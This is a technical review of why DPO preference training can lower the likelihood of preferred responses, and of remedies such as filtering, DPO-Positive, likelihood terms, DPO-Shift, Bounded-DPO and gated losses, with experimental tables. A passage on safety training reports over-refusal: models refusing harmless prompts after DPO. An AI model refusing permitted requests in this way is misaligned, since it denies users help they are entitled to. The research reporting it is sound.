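Razin and colleagues ran the test on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using two ordinary preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they scored every pair and took five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained the model on each subset separately with DPO and measured how the average log-likelihood of that subset's preferred responses changed.

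On UltraFeedback, for every model, preferred responses lost more likelihood the higher their subset scored, without exception. Their likelihood fell severely in the highest-scoring subset and rose in the lowest-scoring one. The team reported similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

Two other measures of similarity did much worse: edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a cause of displacement, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. When the team chose subsets by either measure, the preferred responses gained likelihood at almost every percentile, and the few falls were minor. This suggests that much of the displacement in ordinary preference data comes from a minority of pairs, which these measures fail to identify.

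However, the test used the version of the score without length normalisation, and the comparison did not include difference in length as a baseline. A longer y− contributes more token gradients, which tends to increase the norm of g− and so makes it more likely that both likelihoods fall. Length may therefore be a cause of displacement, but if it explains most of the ranking, counting tokens would work nearly as well as comparing hidden states.

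### Three remedies

For the refusal data, the team switched to the length-normalised score so that filtering would not favour pairs just because their preferred responses were long. They trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 out of 370.

They compared this with two other remedies. The first kept all the pairs and added a likelihood term, an extra supervised loss on the preferred response. The second replaced the pairs with "gold" ones, each combining a randomly chosen refusal with a randomly chosen non-refusal from the responses that come with SORRY-Bench. Various models had written these responses, and human raters had labelled them. *Safety Game* (2025), which uses the same collection, describes a strict criterion under which a response that refuses but then gives substantive harmful help counts as compliance.

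All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues found that filtering and gold pairs raised refusal rates more than the added term did. Ranking the remedies by the change in the log-likelihood of y+ gives a different order.

| Training | Change for Gemma-2B-IT | Change for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | drops sharply |
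| DPO with the added term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | better than with the added term |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | better than with the added term |

For Gemma, most of the drop in the preferred responses' log-likelihood under plain DPO remained after filtering, and for Llama more than half remained, yet both models refused more often. Probability must have moved from the particular refusals in the data to other refusals, which is benign displacement on a large scale. The added term made the preferred responses more likely, as intended, but improved safety less than filtering did. The log-likelihood of y+ is therefore a poor measure of safety here. Filtering changed where the lost probability went, which mattered more than whether y+ lost any. IPO showed the same pattern, with the log-likelihood of y+ falling by 45.9 and 29.2 after filtering.

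The added term did worse even though the team tuned its strength for each model, trying three values and keeping the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

The comparison with filtering has a different weakness, because filtering also shortens training. The 18 filtered pairs fit into one batch of 32, so a single pass over them is one update, compared with about a dozen for the full data. A shorter run might explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. The team also got similar results when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, and refusals dropped again when it kept more. Adding pairs also adds updates, so a random subset of the same size would have been a useful control, but the comparison did not include one. The gold pairs have a similar problem, because the team trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate.

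It is also unclear how much the hidden states add to the judge's labels. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, so keeping only mixed pairs might have much of the same effect. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which describes a lightweight way to update a model's safety behaviour, uses a similar rule. It scores the risk of each response and discards pairs if the two scores are close or the preferred response is too risky. The first condition would remove most pairs of refusals, and the second would remove pairs of unsafe answers. The stated reason is that such pairs give weak or misleading signals, which is close to the argument for CHES filtering.

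Filtering discarded 95% of the data in this experiment, and Chen and colleagues object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method keeps pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods but doesn't apply a preference loss to them. Instead, it makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each change raises the likelihood of y+ and lowers that of y−, and combines the results into an update. Losing data may not matter much for refusals, because the behavior is simple and the model can learn it from a few clear pairs. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering would help with general instruction following, where a pair of similar responses may contain a distinction worth learning.

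### Limits and later evidence

The experiment measured only refusals of unsafe prompts. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so we can't tell how much of the gain from filtering came from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured both and found that a round of DPO for safety improved safety on two datasets but lowered accuracy on a test of over-refusal from 91.84% to 80.67%. With a more standard way of choosing pairs, safety reached 100% while accuracy on the over-refusal test fell as low as 51.82%.

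The experiment was also limited to two models of at most 8 billion parameters, a few hundred prompts and one benchmark. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it on the same models or on larger ones. Razin and colleagues do not claim that the effect is universal, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) used DPO to train a model towards refusals and safe answers, and the share of adversarial prompts that got past its safeguards fell from 59.7% to 3.0%. This does not contradict the refusal experiment, because a model that initially fails on most attacks has far more unsafe answers to learn from than one that already refuses most of the time.

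In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), refusals of harmful prompts fell by three to seven percentage points in three of the five models between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They rose in the other two, though one of those increases is only an estimate. In each model, refusals of harmless prompts moved in the same direction as refusals of harmful ones, although in one model they barely changed. This looks more like a general shift in how readily the models refuse than like probability moving from refusals to harmful answers.

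At a larger scale, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that models in the open OLMo 2 family refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model began to comply when a harmful request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused without one. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Displacement is not the obvious cause here, because in many training pairs the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the dispreferred one refused. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ranked the 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference in the model's internal activations between the two responses matched the unwanted change in behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and dispreferred labels on the same pairs reduced them by 78%, which would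 make little sense if the cause were pairs of near-identical refusals. A drop in refusals after DPO is therefore not enough to diagnose displacement without also checking which responses the pairs favoured.

Some recent safety work avoids the question by changing the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies how much general ability a model loses when its safety training uses DPO with an added likelihood term. This term largely suppressed the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood, but the paper did not test whether displacement would occur without it.

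## Is it enough to hold up the preferred response?

Extra weight on the preferred response usually stops its likelihood from falling, but it does not make the dispreferred response less likely, and too much of it can make both more likely. The oldest fixes all add this weight. DPO-Positive adds it only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model, while several other methods add a supervised loss on the preferred response throughout training.

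### How much extra weight is needed

What matters is the ratio of the update weights, a+/a−, which is always 1 in DPO. Yuan and colleagues derived how large this ratio must be for each likelihood to move the right way. If the two gradients have a positive inner product, y+ rises and y− falls only when

⟨g+, g−⟩/‖g+‖² < a+/a− < ‖g−‖²/⟨g+, g−⟩.

In the earlier example, g+ had length 2, g− had length 3 and their inner product was 4.8, so the likelihood of y+ rises and that of y− falls only if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.875. Both likelihoods fall under DPO because its ratio is too low. A ratio of 3 is high enough that both rise, y+ by 7.2 and y− by 5.4 in the same units as before.

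The upper limit equals the lower limit divided by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 56% higher when the cosine is 0.8, as in the example, but only 11% higher when the cosine is 0.95. The range is therefore easier to miss when the two responses are more alike. Each pair also has its own range, but a training run normally uses one setting for all pairs.

### DPO-Positive

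Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, after they saw DPO lower the likelihood of preferred responses in datasets where the two responses differ by only a few edits. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β(u+ − u− − λ max(0, −u+))),

where λ is a positive constant. The penalty is zero as long as y+ is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that level, −u+ is positive and the expression inside the sigmoid becomes β((1 + λ)u+ − u−). Raising u+ then changes the loss 1 + λ times as much as lowering u− does, so a+/a− jumps from 1 to 1 + λ. It returns to 1 once y+ has recovered.

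This raises the loss when the likelihoods of both responses fall. In the example where the preferred response's log-likelihood fell from −40 to −45 and the dispreferred response's fell from −42 to −60, the DPO loss dropped from 0.693 to 0.241. With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the DPO-Positive loss for the same change rises from 0.693 to 1.46.

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used λ from 5 to 500. The ratio below the reference level was therefore between 6 and 501, far above the upper limit in the example. At a ratio of 6, y+ would rise by 19.2 and y− by 19.8. But the boost stops once y+ is back at its reference level, and ordinary DPO then pushes it down again. If the gradients stayed the same and the steps were small, y+ would hover around that level, with the boost active in about one step out of 25. The ratio would average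 1.2, just enough to stop y+ from falling, and y− would keep falling at about three quarters of its speed under DPO.

DPO-Positive thus does more to keep the probability of y+ from falling than to raise it. A toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* fits this description. A small network learned from four prompts with four possible responses each, two of which did not appear in the prompt's preference pair. Under DPO-Positive, the preferred responses did not become less likely or much more likely, while the probability of the dispreferred ones went to zero. That lost probability had to move to other responses, and for some prompts the training failed to suppress the unseen ones.

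### Adding a likelihood term

The other approach adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on y+ to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β(u+ − u−)) − α log π(y+|x).

The constant α sets the strength of the added likelihood term. Write s for DPO's sigmoid factor, σ(−β(u+ − u−)), which starts at 0.5. The weights are then a+ = βs + α and a− = βs, and their ratio is

a+/a− = (βs + α)/(βs) = 1 + α/(βs).

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the ratio starts at 21. It then grows without limit, because DPO's part of the update shrinks as training succeeds while the added term's coefficient stays the same. Late in training, the update is close to plain supervised fine-tuning on y+, which tends to raise the probability of y− too if the gradients are similar. If the margin shrinks as a result, s grows and DPO's part of the update gets stronger again, but this only counteracts the shrinking margin and does not keep the probability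 of y− at any particular level.

The ratio depends heavily on how a method scales the added term. Pang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and α = 1, but divided the term by the number of tokens in the response. For a 200-token solution, this has the same effect as α = 0.005. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) called their version Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and set α to ηβ with η = 0.005, so their ratio is 1 + 0.005/s.

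| Added term | Ratio at the start (s = 0.5) | At s = 0.05 | At s = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, α = 1, summed over tokens | 21 | 201 | 2,001 |
| β = 0.1, α = 1, averaged over 200 tokens | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| RPO, η = 0.005 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |

With β = 0.1, s reaches 0.05 when the margin has grown by about 29, and 0.005 at about 53. In the running example, where the ratio must lie between 1.2 and 1.875, the summed version starts far above the range and never enters it. The averaged version starts just below the range, enters it when s falls to 0.25, and leaves it when s falls to about 0.057. Real gradients change during training, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that "DPO with α = 1" can describe two very different methods.

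Two related losses use the same idea without DPO's reference model. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed one of them, CPO, for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. CPO applies the sigmoid to the plain margin, log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x), and adds the likelihood term with a coefficient of 1. Its ratio has the same form, except that s depends on the margin itself rather than on how much the margin has grown. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 21 when the two responses are equally likely.

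*SLiC-HF* (2023) describes an older method, which replaces the sigmoid with a hinge. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it, the loss is

L = max(0, δ − log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

The target y_ref is a response from the supervised fine-tuning data, but y+ can be used instead. If it is, the ratio is 1 + λ until the margin reaches δ. Beyond that point the hinge is flat, so a− is zero and only the supervised loss remains.

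### A comparison on Reddit summaries

Yuan and colleagues compared these losses with DPO on the TL;DR summaries, using Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. They trained each model for one epoch without first doing supervised fine-tuning, and tracked the average log-likelihoods of responses in an evaluation set. They set λ to 50 in DPO-Positive and the coefficient of the likelihood terms to 1.

Under DPO, the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses tended to fall. Under DPO-Positive, CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF (a ranking loss with the same kind of likelihood term), the preferred responses consistently became more likely. The added weight on preferred responses therefore had the intended effect, and it did so on responses the models had not trained on.

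DPO-Positive had more effect here than a floor on the preferred response's likelihood would suggest. One possible reason is that the penalty acts on each pair separately. With λ = 50, if a pair's preferred response has fallen below its reference level, the loss pushes that response up 51 times as strongly as it pushes the dispreferred one down. Since all pairs share the model's parameters, these pushes can also raise preferred responses that had not fallen below their reference level.

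A loss that holds up the preferred response may still let the dispreferred one become more likely. Yuan and colleagues report that the two likelihoods rose and fell in step under every loss they tried, including the four that held up y+. This does not determine where y− ends up, since the two also moved in step under SPPO, a loss with a separate target for each response, yet y+ rose and y− fell overall. But nothing in the four losses requires y− to fall, and their high ratios make a joint rise more likely. If y− is an unsafe answer, lowering its likelihood matters more than holding up y+.

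### Two objections

*Rethinking DPO* argues that neither fix is adequate. It objects that the DPO-Positive loss still reaches its minimum when the probability of y− is zero, whatever non-zero probability y+ has. This is correct, because a low enough u− can offset any penalty, although u− must fall further than in DPO to reach the same loss. If y+ has fallen to −45 in the example, DPO reaches a loss of 0.241 when y− is at −60, while DPO-Positive with λ = 5 reaches it when y− is at −85.

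The paper adds that the penalty becomes substantial only when the probability of y+ approaches zero. This fits its plots, in which y+ starts at a probability of 0.4. Halving that probability gives u+ = −0.69, which lowers the value inside the sigmoid by only 0.35 when λ = 5 and β = 0.1. But log-ratios of −5 or lower are common for long responses. At −5, with the same λ and β, the penalty is 2.5, which outweighs the entire gain in margin in the example.

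We also can't infer much about the path training takes from the location of the minimum. When the team trained Qwen 0.5B, a small language model, on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, DPO-Positive made the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, while plain DPO made both less likely. The objection is stronger if it is about where the lost probability goes, since DPO-Positive provides little incentive to move it to y+.

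The likelihood term avoids this flaw. Liu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. Response c is worse than the other two, but the data only include the comparison that a is better than b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, even if a and c have 0.5 each. With the likelihood term added, the loss is lowest when a has all the probability.

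The objection to the likelihood term concerns its strength. *Rethinking DPO* plots the combined loss for several values of α and finds that it behaves much like DPO's at 0.01 and 0.1, works as intended at 1, and drives the probabilities to extremes at 10. It also notes that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the weight on y+. This follows from the formula when the term is summed over tokens, but it does not hold for the method of Pang and colleagues, which the paper cites as an example. For a 200-token solution, their term starts at a tenth of DPO's contribution and matches it only when s has fallen to 0.05.

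The 100-pass run is the main evidence that the added term pulls a model too far from its reference, but it shows only that the term failed to prevent the drift, not that it caused it. The probability of the preferred responses approached 100% and that of the dispreferred ones approached 0%. Asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model wrote a string of meaningless fractions, but the plain DPO model did no better and repeated the equation over and over. The measured divergence from the reference model was 347 with the added term, 372 with plain DPO and 240 with DPO-Positive.

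The run was also extreme, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times as high as in the team's main experiments, which made one to three passes over full datasets. Those experiments had milder results. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
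| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with the added term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |

Each fix beats DPO in two of the table's three columns and loses in the third. The team ran each configuration only once, and the largest gap is 1.6 points, so the results don't establish a ranking. They do suggest that the dangers seen in the long run are small in ordinary training. The paper's own proposal, Bounded-DPO, limits the influence of y− on the loss instead.

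### The case for the likelihood term

The strongest results for the added term come from reasoning tasks. Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write many solutions to each problem, paired correct solutions with wrong ones, and trained the model on the pairs. They then repeated the process with the improved model. The table compares accuracy after one round. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems.

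| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The combination beat both of its parts on all three tests, so supervised fine-tuning alone does not explain the gain. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO scored 83.5% on ARC-Challenge, slightly better than plain DPO, but it did worse than the combined loss on all three tests and reached only 60.3% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the combined loss raised the log-likelihood of correct solutions and lowered that of wrong ones, which is the separation DPO is supposed to produce. The mild weighting may have helped, since averaging over tokens keeps the ratio close to 1 for much of the run.

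Keeping the likelihood of y+ from falling may not be the added term's only benefit, however. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, the likelihood of correct solutions rose only slightly under plain DPO, and the term still improved accuracy. Pang and colleagues also caution that their model wrote both responses in nearly every pair, so both were fairly likely from the start. They leave open whether the term is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere. The small GSM8K loss in the Qwen experiment, which used a ready-made dataset, is compatible with that caution.

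The likelihood term also seems to matter in translation. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 pairs, choosing the best and worst of three translations of each sentence. On translations from English, an automatic quality score rose from 82.66 to 85.74 with CPO, but fell to 82.42 with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations and to 82.07 with DPO. Removing either part of the CPO loss made the results worse. CPO drops the reference model, so the comparison with DPO does not isolate the likelihood term, but they found that adding the term to ordinary DPO also improved results significantly.

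The same scoring model had helped choose the training pairs, which could have inflated the gain. But human raters confirmed an improvement on 400 sentences translated from Chinese into English, with the average rating rising from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. Holding up y+ worked best when training also pushed the model away from plausible mistakes. When the team replaced the dispreferred translations with scrambled copies of the preferred ones, the automatic score for translations from English was only 83.13.

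Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for adding the likelihood term on y+. A reward learned from a limited set of pairs can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in the data, and a model trained on that reward may become more likely to produce them. They therefore look for the model that performs best under a pessimistic reward, one that fits the pairs but scores the model as low as possible relative to a baseline. If the baseline is the set of preferred responses, the algebra that leads from RLHF to DPO turns this problem into the DPO loss plus the likelihood term.

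They prove that with N pairs, the model's shortfall in true reward relative to any model whose responses the data cover well shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem assumes an exact solution to the optimisation problem, so it does not cover how gradients interact during training. Its value of η shrinks at roughly the same rate, so the theorem supports a small likelihood term, not one that outweighs DPO twentyfold.

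Their experiments used such a small term with two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, and the preferred responses stayed notably more likely during training than under DPO. GPT-4 rated the RPO model's answers better than the DPO model's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 comparisons each, neither result is clearly different from an even split, but RPO also scored slightly higher on both of the standard chat benchmarks they tried.

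The added term remains in use. The 2026 study of the alignment tax used it for safety training, although in the refusal experiment it had improved safety less than filtering the pairs did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the iterative method for reasoning, with equal coefficients on the DPO and supervised losses. It explains that a preferred response may be so unlike the model's own writing that DPO doesn't teach the model to produce similar reasoning. That would be a good reason to add the term when a stronger model wrote the preferred responses, but it fits the iterative method less well, since the model then learns mostly from solutions it wrote itself.

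## Is it better to limit the push against the dispreferred response?

Limiting the push usually stops or slows the fall in the preferred response's likelihood, but leaves the dispreferred response more likely than DPO would. This tradeoff is good when y− is just a slightly duller answer, but poor when y− is dangerous. DPO-Shift scales down y−'s term by a constant factor, and ACPO scales it down by a factor that depends on the margin. Bounded-DPO limits how much suppressing y− can reduce the loss, and Gradient-Gated DPO weakens the push once y−'s tokens are improbable. All four raise the ratio a+/a− by lowering a−, whereas DPO-Positive and the added likelihood terms raise a+.

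### A constant discount

DPO-Shift multiplies the log-ratio of y− by a constant f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β(u+ − f u−)).

The weights are a+ = βσ(−β(u+ − f u−)) and a− = f a+, so the ratio a+/a− is always 1/f. In the running example, the likelihoods separate only if this ratio is between 1.2 and 1.875, so f must be between 0.53 and 0.83. With f = 0.75, the log-likelihood of y+ rises by 0.4 and that of y− falls by 1.95, so the margin grows by 2.35. With f = 1, the log-likelihood of y+ falls by 0.8 and that of y− falls by 4.2, so the margin grows by 3.4.

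*DPO-Shift* proves that this trade-off is general. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the log-likelihood of y+ by an extra (1 − f)⟨g+, g−⟩ and the margin by an extra (1 − f)(⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖²), both in units of ηa+. Even for small steps, these formulas are exact only at the start of training, because the two losses later weight y+ differently.

The team checked the signs of both terms on UltraFeedback test pairs, using a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. The first term was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so the discount helps y+ in most cases but hurts it in more than a quarter. The second was negative for 81.7%, so the discount usually reduces the margin. In the remaining pairs, the inner product exceeds ‖g−‖², which is the condition for a DPO step to make both responses more likely.

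The loss values show the same bias over a whole run. The three outcomes in the first table of this reference all have a DPO loss of 0.241. With f = 0.75, the loss is 0.356 if both likelihoods fall, 0.287 if they separate and 0.231 if both rise. DPO-Shift therefore penalises a joint fall, but it gives a lower loss to a joint rise than to separation, even though the joint rise leaves y− 7 times more likely than before training. With f above 1, the bias reverses, and the model can bring the loss ever closer to zero by making both responses less likely. When the team tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

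In the main experiments, the team trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on two preference datasets, with f between 0.5 and 0.99. Smaller values made both the preferred and dispreferred responses in the test data more likely, but fewer pairs had a larger margin than under the reference model. Even f = 0.99 visibly raised the likelihood of preferred responses, with almost no loss of margin. The DPO loss doesn't change when both log-likelihoods shift by the same amount, so a very small penalty may be enough to influence such shifts. The paper plots the distribution of dispreferred likelihoods but gives no averages, so it is hard to tell how much each value of f weakens the suppression of those responses.

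The effect on answer quality was less clear. The models trained on UltraFeedback answered the conversational questions in MT-Bench, and GPT-4o scored their answers out of 10.

| f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Scores near f = 1 vary without a pattern, which suggests that differences of 0.2 are mostly noise. No constant f beat DPO for Qwen, but three schedules that changed f during training did, the best scoring 7.04. Scores drop sharply at f = 0.5 for both models, so the push against y− seems to help.

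Two other comparisons favour DPO-Shift more strongly, but both reward similarity to the preferred responses. With f = 0.95, perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures likelihood rather than quality, and these values mean that the typical token had a probability of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. In head-to-head comparisons, DPO-Shift won consistently when f was close to 1, but the judge model was given the preferred response as a reference answer, and its verdict depended partly on closeness to that answer. The team did not test safety.

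### A cap on the gain from suppression

Bounded-DPO, which *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces the probability of y− in the loss with a mixture of the trained model and the reference model:

π_mix(y−|x) = λπ(y−|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y−|x), with λ between 0 and 1.

In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

L = −log σ(β(u+ − m)), where m = log(λe^(u−) + 1 − λ).

Setting λ = 1 gives DPO. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, m starts at 0 and can never fall below −0.693. If β is 0.1 and u+ stays at zero, reducing the probability of y− to zero lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. To lower the loss further, the probability of y+ has to rise. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when y+ has all the probability, whereas DPO's loss is lowest whenever y− has none.

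The ratio of the weights is

a+/a− = 1 + ((1 − λ)/λ)e^(−u−).

With λ = 0.5, this is 2 at the start, 21 when u− is −3 and 149 when u− is −5. Training on long responses therefore soon resembles supervised fine-tuning on y+. But the push on y+ fades as y+ becomes more likely, unlike the push from an added likelihood term.

The ratio moves back towards 1 if y− becomes more likely than under the reference model. In the running example, the starting ratio of 2 is slightly too high, so the probability of y− rises at first. If the gradients stayed the same, the rise would stop once y− was about 14% more likely than under the reference model. Bounded-DPO would then keep the probability from rising further, but would not push it below its starting value.

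The method comes with a guarantee for y+. If the loss never exceeds its starting value, then

1. π(y+|x)/π_mix(y−|x) ≥ π_ref(y+|x)/π_ref(y−|x), because the two sides are equal at the start and the loss falls only as the left side grows.
2. π_mix(y−|x) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y−|x), because the other part of the mixture can't be negative.
3. π(y+|x) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y+|x), which follows by combining the first two lines.

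With λ = 0.5, y+ can lose at most half its probability, so a log-likelihood of −40 could fall only to −40.7. With λ = 0.9, it could lose nine tenths. The theorem limits displacement but does not rule it out. It also assumes that the dataset contains a single pair and that the loss falls at every step. A real run lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, so the loss on some pairs can rise, and the guarantee does not cover y+ in those pairs.

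Results on the toy task, which has four prompts with four responses each, fit the theory. Under DPO, the preferred and dispreferred responses both lost nearly all their probability. Bounded-DPO and DPO with an added likelihood term both made the preferred responses more likely and suppressed the two unseen responses to each prompt.

In the run that trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 passes, Bounded-DPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses and lowered that of dispreferred ones. Its divergence from the reference model was 177, the lowest of the four methods. The model's answer to X² + 3 = 12 was 3 or −3, which is correct, although there was an error in its working.

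Bounded-DPO also had the best scores in ordinary training.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| Best other method | 26.57 | 73.53 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three comparisons, and with the smaller model it beat DPO on both benchmarks at every λ tested. But each configuration ran only once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so each IFEval score has a sampling error of roughly two points. Small gains also call for caution in general, since *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bounded-DPO team plotted dispreferred likelihoods for the 100-pass run and ran no safety tests.

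### A gate based on token probabilities

*Gradient-Gated DPO* starts from the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability to whatever the model finds most likely. It therefore weakens the push only for responses whose tokens have become improbable. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(u+ − w u−)), where w = σ(k(s − τ)).

The gate w depends on a threshold τ and on s, a summary of the current token probabilities in y−. Setting k = 50 determines how sharply the gate closes. Training treats w as a constant when computing the gradient, so a− = w a+ and the ratio a+/a− is 1/w.

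The paper tests two versions of s. One is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.10. This gate is 50% open when that mean is 0.10 and can fall to 0.7% open, so the ratio ranges from about 1 to about 150. The other is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.005, which is used to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely response. That gate is always at least 43.8% open, which limits the ratio to 2.3.

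Because the gate depends on the current probabilities and not on how far they have fallen, it can stay open during an ordinary fall in the likelihood of both responses. Suppose that y− has 40 tokens and its log-likelihood falls from −42 to −60, as in the first example. Its geometric-mean token probability drops only from 0.35 to 0.22, so the geometric-mean gate stays more than 99% open. The gate would not be half closed until the log-likelihood reached about −92, and y+ could lose most of its probability before then.

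In practice, many dispreferred responses reach the threshold. The team trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on about 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and measured the average change in log-likelihood.

| Training | Margin | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
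| Gate, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Both gates reversed the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood but removed much of the margin. The comparison with IPO suggests that a large part of the benefit comes from the smaller margin itself. IPO uses a fixed target margin, and here its margin grew exactly as much as it did under the geometric-mean gate. IPO avoided most of the fall without a gate, and the gate raised the preferred responses' likelihood by about two more log units.

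The last column is harder to interpret because it includes shuffled words and answers to other questions, which a good model doesn't need to keep likely. A fall in this column shows that probability has become more concentrated, but not that the model has become worse.

DPO-Shift barely helped, unlike in its original paper. The comparison describes it as a discount that changes during training, so it may have used a milder setting than the constant values that worked best. The size of the gate's effect is also uncertain. In a separate test of different thresholds, with the same model, dataset and training budget, the preferred responses changed by −4.84 under DPO and +3.50 under the default geometric-mean gate.

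The direction was more consistent, as preferred responses became more likely under gating in all eight combinations of four models (up to 7 billion parameters) and two datasets. This is partly because the gate slows the growth of the margin inside the sigmoid, so a+ stays large for longer. In the Pythia run, the average a+ fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with either gate.

The evidence on output quality is thin. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts and preferred the gated model in 52% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the setting. As in the DPO-Shift test, the judges chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference. Many answers from the small models, gated or not, repeated the same text over and over. In one comparison, the DPO model won even though its description of the sea repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. The paper leaves tests of the balance between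 safety and helpfulness to future work.

### An adaptive discount for models that process images

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, apply a discount to models that answer questions about images. Their concern is that both responses often contain the same correct descriptions of an image. If DPO lowers the likelihood of those descriptions, the model may fall back on what usually appears in text and describe objects that are not there. Their loss is

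L = −log σ(β(u+ − c u−)), where c = (βu+ − δ(n+ + n−))/(βu−).

Here n+ and n− are the numbers of tokens in the two responses, and δ = 0.1 sets a target for the scaled margin β(u+ − u−). The target grows with the length of the responses. In practice the team limits c to between 0.3 and 0.95 and treats it as a constant during training, so a− = c a+ and the ratio a+/a− lies between 1.05 and 3.3.

If y− has become less likely than under the reference model, c stays at 0.95 until the scaled margin reaches the target, then shrinks as the margin grows. For two 10-token responses, the target is 2, and a pair that reaches it still has about a quarter of its initial influence on training. For two 100-token responses, the target is 20, where the sigmoid factor is about two billionths, so the pair has almost no influence left when c starts to shrink. Taken literally, the formula is therefore nearly the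 same as DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 for long responses, and the adaptive part matters only for short ones.

If y− has become more likely than under the reference model while βu+ is below the target, the fraction is negative and c takes its lowest value, 0.3. The push against y− is therefore weakest when there is most reason to strengthen it. The paper analyses only the case where y− has become less likely, which it describes as the dominant one in training.

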